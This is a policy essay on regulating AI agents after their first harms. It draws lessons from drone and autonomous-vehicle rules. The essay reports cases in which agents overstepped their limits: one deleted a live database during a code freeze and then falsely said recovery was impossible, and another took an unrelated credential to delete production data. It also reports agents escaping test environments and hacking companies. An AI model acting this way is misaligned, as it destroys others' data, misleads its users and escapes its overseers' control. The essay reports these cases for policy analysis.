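# Policy measures between prohibition and inaction after the first harms from AI agents

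## Early harms from AI agents and the range of possible responses

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running code, browsing the web or spending money. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, but an agent's output goes straight into other software and can take effect before anyone has read it. In 2025 and 2026, agents caused their first documented harms to outsiders, including deleted databases and break-ins at a few organisations. Most of these harms were small. Governments and companies then had to work out which measures, between banning agents and doing nothing, suit harms of this size, and what should trigger those measures.

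Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents are hard to regulate because they plan and adapt over long sequences of actions and people oversee them only some of the time. Existing rules, especially the European Union's AI Act, are mostly designed for a stable product whose effects pass through a human user. The paper opens with a minor case in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

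### How an agent acts

An agent has four parts. The model is a trained program that takes in the task and the record so far and produces the next step. Tools, such as a command line, a browser or an API (a set of commands that one program accepts from another), are used to carry out that step. Credentials are passwords and tokens (long strings of characters that work like keys) that other systems check before carrying out a request. In the loop, software around the model carries out each step, feeds the result back to the model and requests another step, until the task ends or a person stops it.

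Several parties supply these parts. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's essay, distinguishes three roles. The developer writes the standing instructions and decides whether the agent must ask for confirmation. The deployer supplies credentials and chooses which systems the agent can reach. The user makes the immediate request. One company may fill more than one of these roles. Brinsa also distinguishes instructions from access, and this distinction matters more for policy. An instruction is text that the model reads along with its other input and may or may not act on. Access depends on what other systems will accept, and it usually determines how much damage is possible.

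### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing it in ordinary language. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held real records. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

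The German technology site heise, in *Artificial intelligence*, traced the sequence from Lemkin's screenshots. The database appeared to be empty, and the agent ran a database command without asking. The agent could reach live data because Replit then used a single database for previews, testing and production. SaaStr admitted it had never imagined such an arrangement.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that no recovery was possible. A backup existed, and Lemkin restored the data by hand. According to heise, the app was a demonstration but the data were real, Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, and Replit promised compensation. Fortune (2025) quoted the agent's statement that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", but the project was nine days old. An agent's account of its own failure is more output from the same model, so it is poor evidence of what went wrong or how much anyone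 lost.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within 72 hours. Replit would automatically separate development from production databases and keep the agent to the development side by default. It would also make restoring data easier and add a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr judged that the separation would have prevented the deletion, but noted that users still could not enforce a true code freeze.

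The second case affected people who had never chosen to use an agent. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When a credential did not match, the agent searched for another, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted a storage volume containing the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's API required no confirmation.

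On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS resorted to using a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, and expected the billing records to take weeks to correct.

The data were back by Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway restored everything within 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site. According to Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent's command had also made the backups look unavailable on screen. The lasting harm seems to have been about two days of disruption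 and a good deal of manual work, mostly for PocketOS and small rental firms.

The two companies disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and wrote that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's sign-up steps did not make the choice obvious. On either account, the token allowed far more than the job required. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted immediately. After the incident, Railway gave the API the same 48 hours.

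Both agents broke written rules while staying within the access they had. Each vendor quickly made a technical fix that made the destructive step impossible or reversible, but only in its own product. Replit's changes of July 2025 did not protect Railway's customers nine months later, and similar reports have continued. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the agent had access to the production server.

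### Deployed agents, test escapes and misuse

The deletions at Replit and PocketOS were harms caused by deployed agents, meaning agents in real use by customers or inside the company that developed them. Public debate often confuses these harms with two other kinds of event.

One early harm is the test escape, in which an agent reaches systems outside its test. In July 2026, models from OpenAI got out of their test environment and into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had hacked companies during tests, as the International Bar Association recounted in *Artificial intelligence* that September. In these cases the developer chose the task and built the test environment, and the affected organisations were not parties to the test.

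The other is misuse, in which a person directs an agent to do harm, and the agent may work exactly as that person wishes. Gardhouse and colleagues treat misuse and unreliable performance as separate problems. They find that the AI Act itself covers misuse relatively little, while the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets out extensive precautions.

The distinction matters because a different party could have prevented each event. Access tokens with narrower permissions and a delay on deletions would have helped PocketOS, but they would do little against a determined criminal, who can give an agent all of his own access. Better isolation in a developer's laboratory would help stop agents from escaping tests, but it would not have helped PocketOS.

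Much of the policy activity of late 2026 followed test escapes. The International Bar Association linked the July disclosures to new calls for regulation. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would welcome safety requirements for the most advanced laboratories, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that development needed to slow down. A British parliamentary committee also asked for a statutory AI oversight body, but it was responding to matters such as deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data. Still, the events that influenced policy most were different in kind from those in which ordinary businesses had lost data.

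### The measures, from mildest to most severe

The table orders eight measures by how heavily each burdens the companies that make or use agents. The last column shows how each would apply to the PocketOS deletion.

| Measure | How it works | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary norms | Companies adopt safeguards that no law demands | A 48-hour delay on deletions would have made this one reversible |
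| Enforcement of existing law | Regulators and courts apply consumer, contract or hacking law to whoever stands behind the agent | Possible compensation afterwards |
| Reporting duties | Companies must tell an authority about defined incidents | Reports of earlier deletions might have warned Railway |
| Agent identification | Others can tell that an agent is acting, and for whom | Railway could have treated the command differently from a routine script |
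| Sandboxing requirements | Agents must run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach | The agent could not have reached the token or the live data |
| Capability-specific restriction | A rule limits one ability or use and leaves the rest of the system alone | A rule against agents deleting live data would have covered the case |
| Suspension | An authority takes a system out of service until its maker meets set conditions | None beforehand; a halt to further use afterwards |
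| Ban | The law prohibits the system outright | No deletion, and none of the agent's useful work |

A sandbox in this sense is different from a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for trying out products under relaxed rules.

More severe measures do not necessarily protect better. The mildest measure in the table would have spared PocketOS most of its trouble, while a suspension would have come too late. The weakness of voluntary norms is that some companies may not adopt them. Railway adopted the delay for its API after a customer had lost data, and other hosts remained free to go without it. The table's order of severity is also approximate in the middle, since a sandbox for laboratory tests may cost a developer less than a duty to identify every agent it sells.

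Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, advocates enforcing existing law. On 25 September 2026 he rejected the idea that agents are independent actors. He argued that when AI companies had said a system slipped out of control, the records later showed it doing what people had told it to do. According to Brinsa, Ferguson wanted to rely on powers the FTC already had, and suggested that its authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. Five days later the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, as the Associated Press reported in *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026).

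PocketOS does not fit Ferguson's account well, because nobody told the agent to delete anything and its written rules were against it. The law could still hold someone responsible, since people supplied the token and built the API. But Ferguson's remarks are a statement of intent, and no court ruling backs them. Existing law may also cover agents unevenly. In *A view from DC*, an opinion piece for a privacy professionals' association, Zweifel-Keegan argues that consumer protection liability extends to the acts of autonomous agents, while criminal hacking laws may not be so broad. Ferguson has also taken a narrow view of developers' liability for misuse. Ferguson's 2024 dissent in a case about a writing tool that could produce fake reviews argued that a provider is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to break the law.

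### The enforcement pyramid

A graduated response is a set of measures of rising severity, matched to the harm or risk shown so far. The idea owes a great deal to *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book about how public agencies get businesses to comply. Its enforcement pyramid has six layers. The agency begins with persuasion. If that fails, it escalates to a warning letter, a civil fine, prosecution, a temporary licence suspension or plant closure, and finally revocation of the licence. The width of each layer represents its share of all enforcement, so most enforcement happens at the bottom.

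They add a second pyramid for whole industries. It starts with self-regulation and rises to enforced self-regulation, in which firms write their own rules and the state ratifies and enforces them. Above that come state rules where the regulator decides whether to punish violations, and then state rules with automatic punishment. The measures for agents mostly resemble this second pyramid, since a reporting duty or a sandboxing requirement binds every firm in its scope, not only one offender.

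They argue against relying on one drastic sanction because the threat of using it lacks credibility. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, because the public would accept it only in extreme cases. The station's managers know this, so the threat deters them less. Suppose there are five offences of rising seriousness and only two punishments, which fit the third and fourth. The two lightest offences then go unpunished, and the gravest is punished too lightly. Very strict law can therefore lead to too little regulation. A legislature that saw a ban as its only answer to AI agents would have the same problem after PocketOS. Few members would vote to prohibit agents over a deletion that Railway reversed by Sunday, so the legislature would do nothing.

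Regulators still need the severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid. A firm that expects to bargain with its regulator will often put off compliance, since delay carries little penalty and may win concessions. Delay is no longer worthwhile if each refusal brings a heavier penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore predict that the more severe the final sanction, the less often an agency will need to use it. Their evidence is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group with enormous powers that they almost never used, but the authors concede that the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the others.

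The pyramid has two limits when applied to agents. First, regulators move up it in response to a firm's resistance, not the amount of harm. Replit and Railway both made changes within days, so the pyramid would place them at the base however much data their customers lost. A response that rises with harm could treat them quite differently. Second, John Braithwaite's later summary of the theory describes a presumption in favour of the lower steps until they fail, and each failure may mean another incident. That is tolerable where someone can restore a backup, but much harder to defend where a single event could do lasting damage on a large scale. The 1992 book says that the best strategy depends on context, regulatory culture and history. It also has regulators move down the pyramid when an industry performs well, which matters for any measure that a government adopts in haste after an incident.

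### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the condition that sets off a legal duty or a new measure. For AI agents, it can be actual harm, observed behaviour, measured ability or the number of users.

Railway's 48-hour delay is an example of a measure triggered by harm. Harm is the easiest trigger to justify to the public, but it is also the latest. It can also be hard to measure at the time. PocketOS had lost three months of records on Saturday but had them back on Sunday. A duty to report serious interruption would have applied, but a duty to report permanent data loss would not have in the end.

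A behaviour trigger applies whether or not anyone was harmed. After the July test escapes, for example, Anthropic built a monitor that automatically blocks any action resembling an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment. These triggers catch near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. They depend on good records and some agreement about how to interpret them. That agreement will probably be hard to reach, judging by Ferguson's dispute with the AI companies.

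Ability triggers can take effect before any incident. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them once the computation used to train it passes a set threshold. Such a rule works only as well as the test or proxy it relies on. The vending machine experiment is a small example of how a test can mislead, since the system that did well in Anthropic's offices failed at the newspaper's.

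The number of users is the simplest of the four to check. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, reserves its heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This kind of threshold reflects how many people a failure could affect, and it spares small firms the cost of compliance. It is a weak guide to how likely a failure is. For example, counting Cursor's users would not have revealed the token in PocketOS's files.

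## Drones: registration, flight limits and remote identification

American drone rules grew out of events about as small as the deletion at PocketOS. In the early hours of 26 January 2015, an off-duty employee of a US intelligence agency lost control of a friend's drone in central Washington, and it crashed on the grounds of the White House. The crash injured nobody, and the man reported himself the same day. If he had not come forward, the Secret Service would have had no official record of who owned the drone.

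### Registration

Eleven months later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, required drone owners to register. The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) cited the White House crash and other events that year. Debris from a falling drone cut and bruised a baby in Pasadena. Another drone brought down a power line in West Hollywood, initially affecting 640 customers. Drones over a California wildfire grounded four firefighting aircraft, and officials put the cost of the failed mission at $10,000 to $15,000.

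The FAA also pointed to reports of potentially unsafe flights, which rose from 238 in 2014 to 1,133 in the first eleven months of 2015. Much of that rise may reflect growing sales. The agency estimated that hobbyists flew 200,000 small drones in 2014 and would buy another 1.6 million in 2015, half of them in the last quarter. By those estimates, the number of drones grew about as fast as the number of reports.

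Many of the reports did not describe near misses. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, a hobbyists' association, found that only 27 of the 764 reports the FAA released in August 2015 explicitly described one. *Drone Sightings and Close Encounters* (Gettinger and Michel, 2015) used a wider definition, which included any drone within 500 feet of an aircraft. It classed 327 of 921 incidents as close encounters and identified 28 in which a pilot had manoeuvred to avoid a collision. The two counts differ mainly because of their definitions. By either count, most reports described a drone seen where it should not have been. The distances are also doubtful, since pilots usually judged them by eye from a moving aircraft.

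The rule covered drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and less than 55 pounds. Owners registered online and marked the drone with a number. Hobbyists paid $5 to cover all their drones for three years, while other users paid $5 per drone. Registrants also had to read a summary of the safety rules, and the FAA counted educating new owners as one of the main benefits of registration. Owners who failed to register could face a civil penalty of up to $27,500, or a criminal fine of up to $250,000 and three years in prison. The FAA's advisory task force noted that these penalties were created to deter drug traffickers and tax evaders, and asked for milder ones for hobbyists. The agency kept the maximums but said it would use education as well as enforcement, which is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

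The FAA issued its drone registration rule without the usual public comment, arguing that it could not wait while some 800,000 new drones entered use in a single quarter. But in 2012 Congress had barred the agency from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", a term that covers drones flown for recreation within sight of the operator. John Taylor, a hobbyist from the Washington area, sued, and in May 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule for model aircraft. Kavanaugh (2017), in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, accepted that registration might improve safety but held that only Congress could lift its own prohibition. Congress restored the rule in December 2017 through a clause in a defence act (reproduced by Rupprecht Law, a legal practice specialising in drones).

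During the gap, in September 2017, a hobbyist's drone struck an Army helicopter near New York and slightly damaged a rotor blade. The operator had flown it out of sight and did not know about the collision. Investigators traced him through a drone part lodged in the helicopter and the manufacturer's sales records, rather than through the register the FAA had created for this purpose.

It is hard to show that registration made flying safer. According to Judge Pillard (2022), in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson*, owners had registered 865,505 drones by mid-2022, but that figure does not show how many drones went unregistered. Reports of unauthorised flights rose from an average of between three and four a day in 2015 to six a day in 2019. More people were flying drones by 2019, so the rise does not prove that registration failed.

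### Part 107: limits on height, place and sight

The FAA published Part 107, the main rule on commercial drones, in June 2016. The agency was acting on a 2012 instruction from Congress to find a way to admit small drones to the national airspace, not responding to an accident. Commercial operators had until then needed individual exemptions, but under Part 107 they could fly without one if they stayed within set limits.

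Part 107 confined small drones to daylight or twilight, to certain areas, and to flights within the operator's sight (Garland 2018, *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*). Drones generally have to stay below 400 feet, and pilots have to take a written test to get the certificate they need. Within those limits, pilots may use the same drone to photograph a house, inspect a bridge or survey a field. Part 107 is therefore an early example of a capability-specific restriction. The FAA only had to decide which flights were risky enough to need separate permission, not whether drones as a whole were safe.

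To get that permission, called a waiver, an operator who wants to exceed a limit applies to the FAA and explains how they will keep the flight safe. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that in practice the sight rule requires a pilot or a chain of observers to watch the drone for the whole flight. This suits a roof inspection but not a search for damage along dozens of miles of coast after a storm.

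The FAA has relaxed its limit on night flight, which was for years the most common reason for a waiver. *Drones*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that since April 2021 pilots have been free to fly at night without a waiver if they have completed the relevant training or test and the drone carries a flashing light visible for three miles. The FAA first allowed night flights case by case, learned which precautions worked, and then wrote them into the general rule.

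Part 107 also requires pilots to tell the FAA within ten days about any accident that causes serious injury, loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. The threshold is low and easy to apply, but it leaves out many incidents, including all near misses. The White House crash would probably have fallen below it, as would the grounding of the firefighting aircraft, because delay is not damage to property. Much of PocketOS's loss was disruption and staff time, so a similarly worded duty could have missed that incident too.

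Taylor also challenged Part 107 and lost in July 2018. The court found no conflict with the 2012 law because the rule exempted the hobbyists whom that law protected. Three months later Congress sharply narrowed that protection, and most hobbyists became subject to FAA rules on registration and identification.

### Remote ID

A number on a drone's body can be read only from close up, so it helps after a crash but not during a flight. In 2016 Congress told the FAA to develop a way of identifying drones from a distance. The result was Remote ID, which the agency likens to a "digital license plate". It is the closest physical precedent for identifying software agents.

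A drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts the time and its serial number, position, altitude, speed and any emergency status from take-off to shutdown. It also broadcasts the position of the control station, which is usually where the pilot is. Owners of older drones can attach a module that sends most of the same information but gives the take-off point instead of the pilot's position. Drones with neither may fly only in areas the FAA has recognised for this purpose, often the fields of model aircraft clubs.

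Anybody nearby with a smartphone and the right app can read the signal, which carries perhaps a mile. It contains the drone's serial number but no name, and the FAA registration database that links the number to a person is closed to the public. Until 2023 the FAA could give an owner's details to the police only in connection with its own enforcement work. GAO's *Drones* (2024), an audit of Remote ID, reports that a change effective in September 2023 allowed the FAA to share them with any government agency investigating a possible breach of a law that agency enforces.

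The rule took more than four years to get from proposal to full enforcement:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The FAA proposes the rule |
| 15 January 2021 | The FAA publishes the final rule |
| 16 September 2022 | Manufacturers must build Remote ID into new drones, with leniency until 16 December |
| 16 September 2023 | Operators must comply |
| 16 March 2024 | The FAA's period of leniency for operators ends |

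Tyler Brennan, who owned the drone shop RaceDayQuads, asked the courts to strike the rule down as warrantless surveillance. The D.C. Circuit (2022), which had also heard Taylor's cases, refused, holding that people who fly drones in the open air have little reason to expect their location to stay private. It reasoned that the signal was local, that the FAA had no plans to store it, that hobbyists flew for only about 94 minutes a month on average, and that there were limits on who could match a serial number to an owner. It left pilots free to sue later over particular uses of the data.

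That last argument has weakened since the July 2022 ruling, because the FAA widened police access just over a year later. A pilot who objected to a specific police search would have a different case from Brennan's, and the court expressly declined to say how it would decide such a case.

Wider formal access did not at first help the police much in practice. GAO found that in early 2024, a police officer who had a drone's serial number had to ask one of 25 FAA agents for the owner's name. These agents covered the whole country and also worked on other matters, such as drug smuggling. They typically replied within 48 hours, by which time the flight was over. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said such delays would slow their response. State and local forces also knew little about Remote ID. GAO's interviewees were not chosen as a representative sample, but the number of agents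 and the reply times came from the FAA.

By January 2026, the FAA had built a tool that lets authorised users look up registrations, and the Department of Homeland Security had agreed to use it, according to GAO's updates to the audit. In March 2026 the FAA showed police forces an app that displays registration data for drones flying nearby. GAO still lists Homeland Security's own app as unfinished. The useful part of the system, a quick way to find out who is flying, arrived about two years after the FAA began to enforce the broadcasting duty.

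The FAA first proposed that drones send their data over the internet, as well as broadcasting it, to private companies that would store it. Dropping this requirement helped the rule survive in court, but commercial operators told GAO that a short-range broadcast is not enough to manage drone traffic, which needs live data over a wide area. Remote ID also does not reveal a pilot who switches it off or builds a drone without it. Department of Justice officials saw some value even in these cases, because a drone that broadcasts nothing stands out as one to investigate. GAO's audit examined how the police and industry could use the signal, but did not measure how many drones were sending it.

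### Gatwick and the British rules

Britain's best-known drone incident caused far more disruption than anything on the FAA's list, but its facts are less certain. On the evening of 19 December 2018, Gatwick, the country's second-busiest airport, closed its runway after staff reported drones nearby. Further reports kept it closed most of the time until the morning of 21 December. The closure affected about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers.

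Sussex Police collected 129 reports of sightings and attributed 109 to credible witnesses, including airport staff and police officers, but no verified photograph or video of a drone has emerged. The police arrested an innocent local couple and later paid them £200,000 in damages and legal costs. The investigation ended in September 2019 without a suspect. All of the harm came from the closure, and without knowing whether there was a drone, we can't tell whether closing was a sensible precaution or an expensive mistake.

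Ministers had already legislated for registration and an online test in May 2018, seven months before the Gatwick closure, and both became compulsory in November 2019 for drones of 250 grams or more. The clearest response to the closure came in March 2019, when the government extended the no-fly zone around airports from one kilometre to about five. Anyone who flew a drone over Gatwick's runway had already broken the one-kilometre rule, so the change would have done little against a deliberate intruder. It probably helps more with careless flyers, and it gives the police an earlier reason to step in. A 2021 act let officers order a pilot to land and search people for drones in some circumstances.

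Gatwick's purchase of detection equipment came closer to solving the airport's problem, which was that nobody could tell whether a drone was there. Britain has since moved towards the American model. From January 2026, pilots of drones of 100 grams or more must pass the test, and many new models must broadcast a remote identification signal. Most other drones must do so by 2028.

### Geofencing, and its withdrawal

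Manufacturers had meanwhile introduced geofencing, which no American law required. The software compares a drone's satellite position with a map and stops the drone from entering marked zones. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, made the drone that crashed at the White House. Within days of the crash, it announced an update to keep its drones from flying within 25 kilometres of central Washington.

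DJI's geofencing came faster than anything a regulator did, much as Replit and Railway moved faster than any legislature. It also worked before the flight, whereas registration and Remote ID mostly help find the operator afterwards. But DJI could also remove it, and did so in the United States in January 2025. Its drones now show a warning that the pilot can dismiss. DJI argued that the pilot should bear the responsibility and that Remote ID had made enforcement easier. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that years of evidence showed geofencing had improved safety.

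A few days earlier, a drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, punched a hole in its wing and put it out of service. The pilot had flown the drone more than a mile away and lost sight of it. His lawyers said that he had relied on DJI's geofencing, which had not stopped him. If so, the software failed, and relying on it may have made him less careful. DJI's reliance on Remote ID was also optimistic in January 2025, because the police still had no quick way to look up a drone's owner.

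### Flying beyond the operator's sight

The largest remaining question is when drones may routinely fly out of their operators' sight, as deliveries and long inspections require. The FAA has been gaining experience through a trial programme called BEYOND, which had recorded 70,563 flights when its first phase ended in 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. The auditors wanted better analysis of the data.

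In August 2025 the agency proposed Part 108, a general rule to replace individual waivers for such flights. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* sets out its main limits, which would keep drones at or below 400 feet and require them to take off from sites with controlled access. Drones must always give way under Part 107, but the proposal would in some circumstances require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to a drone. Exceptions would apply near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, calls this right-of-way change the most contested provision in the proposal, and the FAA reopened public comment on it in early 2026.

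The argument for the change is that a drone can avoid an aircraft far more reliably if the aircraft transmits its position. But a pilot may be unable to see something as small as a drone in time to give way, and many older private aircraft carry no transmitter. The supporting technology is not ready either. AVweb's *GAO Flags Gaps in Drone Airspace Safety* reports that the FAA wants aircraft and drones to eventually exchange positions electronically, but lacks a sufficiently detailed plan to achieve this.

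The FAA has missed several deadlines. It published the proposal almost a year after Congress's deadline, then missed a presidential deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final rule. It sent that rule to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). More than ten years after the FAA wrote the sight limit into Part 107, most commercial operators still need a waiver to fly beyond it. The FAA set up registration about two months after announcing the plan, but relaxing the sight limit has taken much longer because the agency must first be satisfied that something else will prevent collisions.

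## Autonomous vehicles: crash reports and permits that can be suspended

Part 107 lets a drone pilot fly without asking permission, provided the flight stays within fixed limits. California has been more cautious with autonomous cars. A company there needs permission for each step towards a driverless taxi service, and the state can withdraw it. Since 2021 a federal order has also required companies to report crashes. Regulators have used both the permits and the crash reports to respond to failures, most recently after robotaxis drove into freeway roadworks in November 2026.

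### California's permit stages

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit for autonomous vehicles. The first allows testing with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and can take over. The second allows testing with nobody at the wheel. The third, the deployment permit, lets a company offer its cars for public use.

Companies must complete these stages in order. Rules adopted in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of driving at each testing stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Fifty thousand miles of testing can reveal frequent faults but is far too little to show how often a car will seriously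 injure someone.

Deployment can also expand in stages. The California Public Utilities Commission, or CPUC (2026), which separately licenses passenger services, described the process in a letter about Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. An applicant must define the conditions in which its cars are designed to operate, such as types of road and weather. The DMV grants the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk within those conditions. To change the conditions later, for example by adding freeways, the company must amend its application.

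The DMV can also suspend or revoke a company's permit, immediately if necessary. For years it had little formal power to impose lesser restrictions. In August 2023, after a robotaxi belonging to Waymo's rival Cruise collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed. The 2026 rules let the DMV order limits on the number of cars, where they drive, how fast, and in what weather.

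The same rules added milder measures. Since 1 July 2026 a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can send its manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's guide *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Emergency officials can also close an area electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. This is similar to the geofencing DJI once built into its drones, but the companies can't choose to remove it.

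### The death in Tempe

A company could avoid California's permits by testing elsewhere. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco streets without a testing permit, arguing that it did not need one because a person monitored each car. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations. Uber then moved the cars to Arizona, which had no comparable permit and whose governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed them.

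On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from crossings. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

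The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

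Uber stopped all testing on public roads straight after the crash and soon settled with Herzberg's family. Ducey suspended its testing in Arizona eight days after her death, and in May Uber closed its programme there. It resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh that December, with two people in each car, and sold its self-driving business in 2020. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

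Arizona acted quickly, but it suspended only one company, which had already stopped testing. Other companies continued to test in the state. California's permit rules might not have saved Herzberg either, because Uber's car had a safety driver, and the first permit stage depends heavily on that person paying attention. The crash harmed somebody who had no part in the test, as did the AI agents' escapes from tests in 2026.

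In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board called for a federal review of test vehicles before they use public roads, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019). The recommendation went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. NHTSA let companies decide whether to submit safety assessments. Its main compulsory measure, introduced in 2021, applies after a crash.

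### The Standing General Order

Before 2021, NHTSA often heard about crashes involving automated vehicles late or not at all. Carmakers filed quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries, but only when someone had alleged a defect, and the reports did not identify which vehicles were automated.

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on 29 June 2021. The order initially went to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). It binds only the manufacturers and operators it names, not private owners. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a person must keep watching the road. Millions of privately owned cars have a Level 2 system.

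A crash counts if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it. This includes cases where the software hands control back to a person just before the impact. According to NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), an unverified allegation is enough to start the reporting period, even if the company learns of it from a news report. A company that reported late, incompletely or untruthfully faced civil penalties of up to $22,992 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $115 million for a related series of violations. These limits have since risen to $27,874 and about $139 million.

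NHTSA has loosened the deadlines and thresholds twice. In the table, a vulnerable road user is anyone who is not in a vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

| Version | More serious crashes, both technologies | Other crashes of automated driving systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | One day, with an update on the tenth day, for a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a tow-away or the involvement of a vulnerable road user | Monthly, however slight the damage |
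| 2023 | Five days if the crash led only to a tow-away or an airbag deployment; one day for the rest | Monthly, however slight the damage |
| 2025 | Five days for all; a vulnerable road user must have been struck; tow-aways no longer count for Level 2 | Monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

The 2023 change addressed an early complaint from the industry. Companies had objected to filing urgent reports on minor crashes, particularly when the car was towed for reasons unrelated to the damage (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

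In 2025 NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline. Companies had complained that it forced them to keep staff on call every weekend and holiday, and that hurried reports were more likely to be wrong. NHTSA accepted much of this in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, noting that its own follow-up often did not begin for several days and that most companies contacted it directly after a noteworthy crash anyway. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and ended monthly filings from companies with nothing to report.

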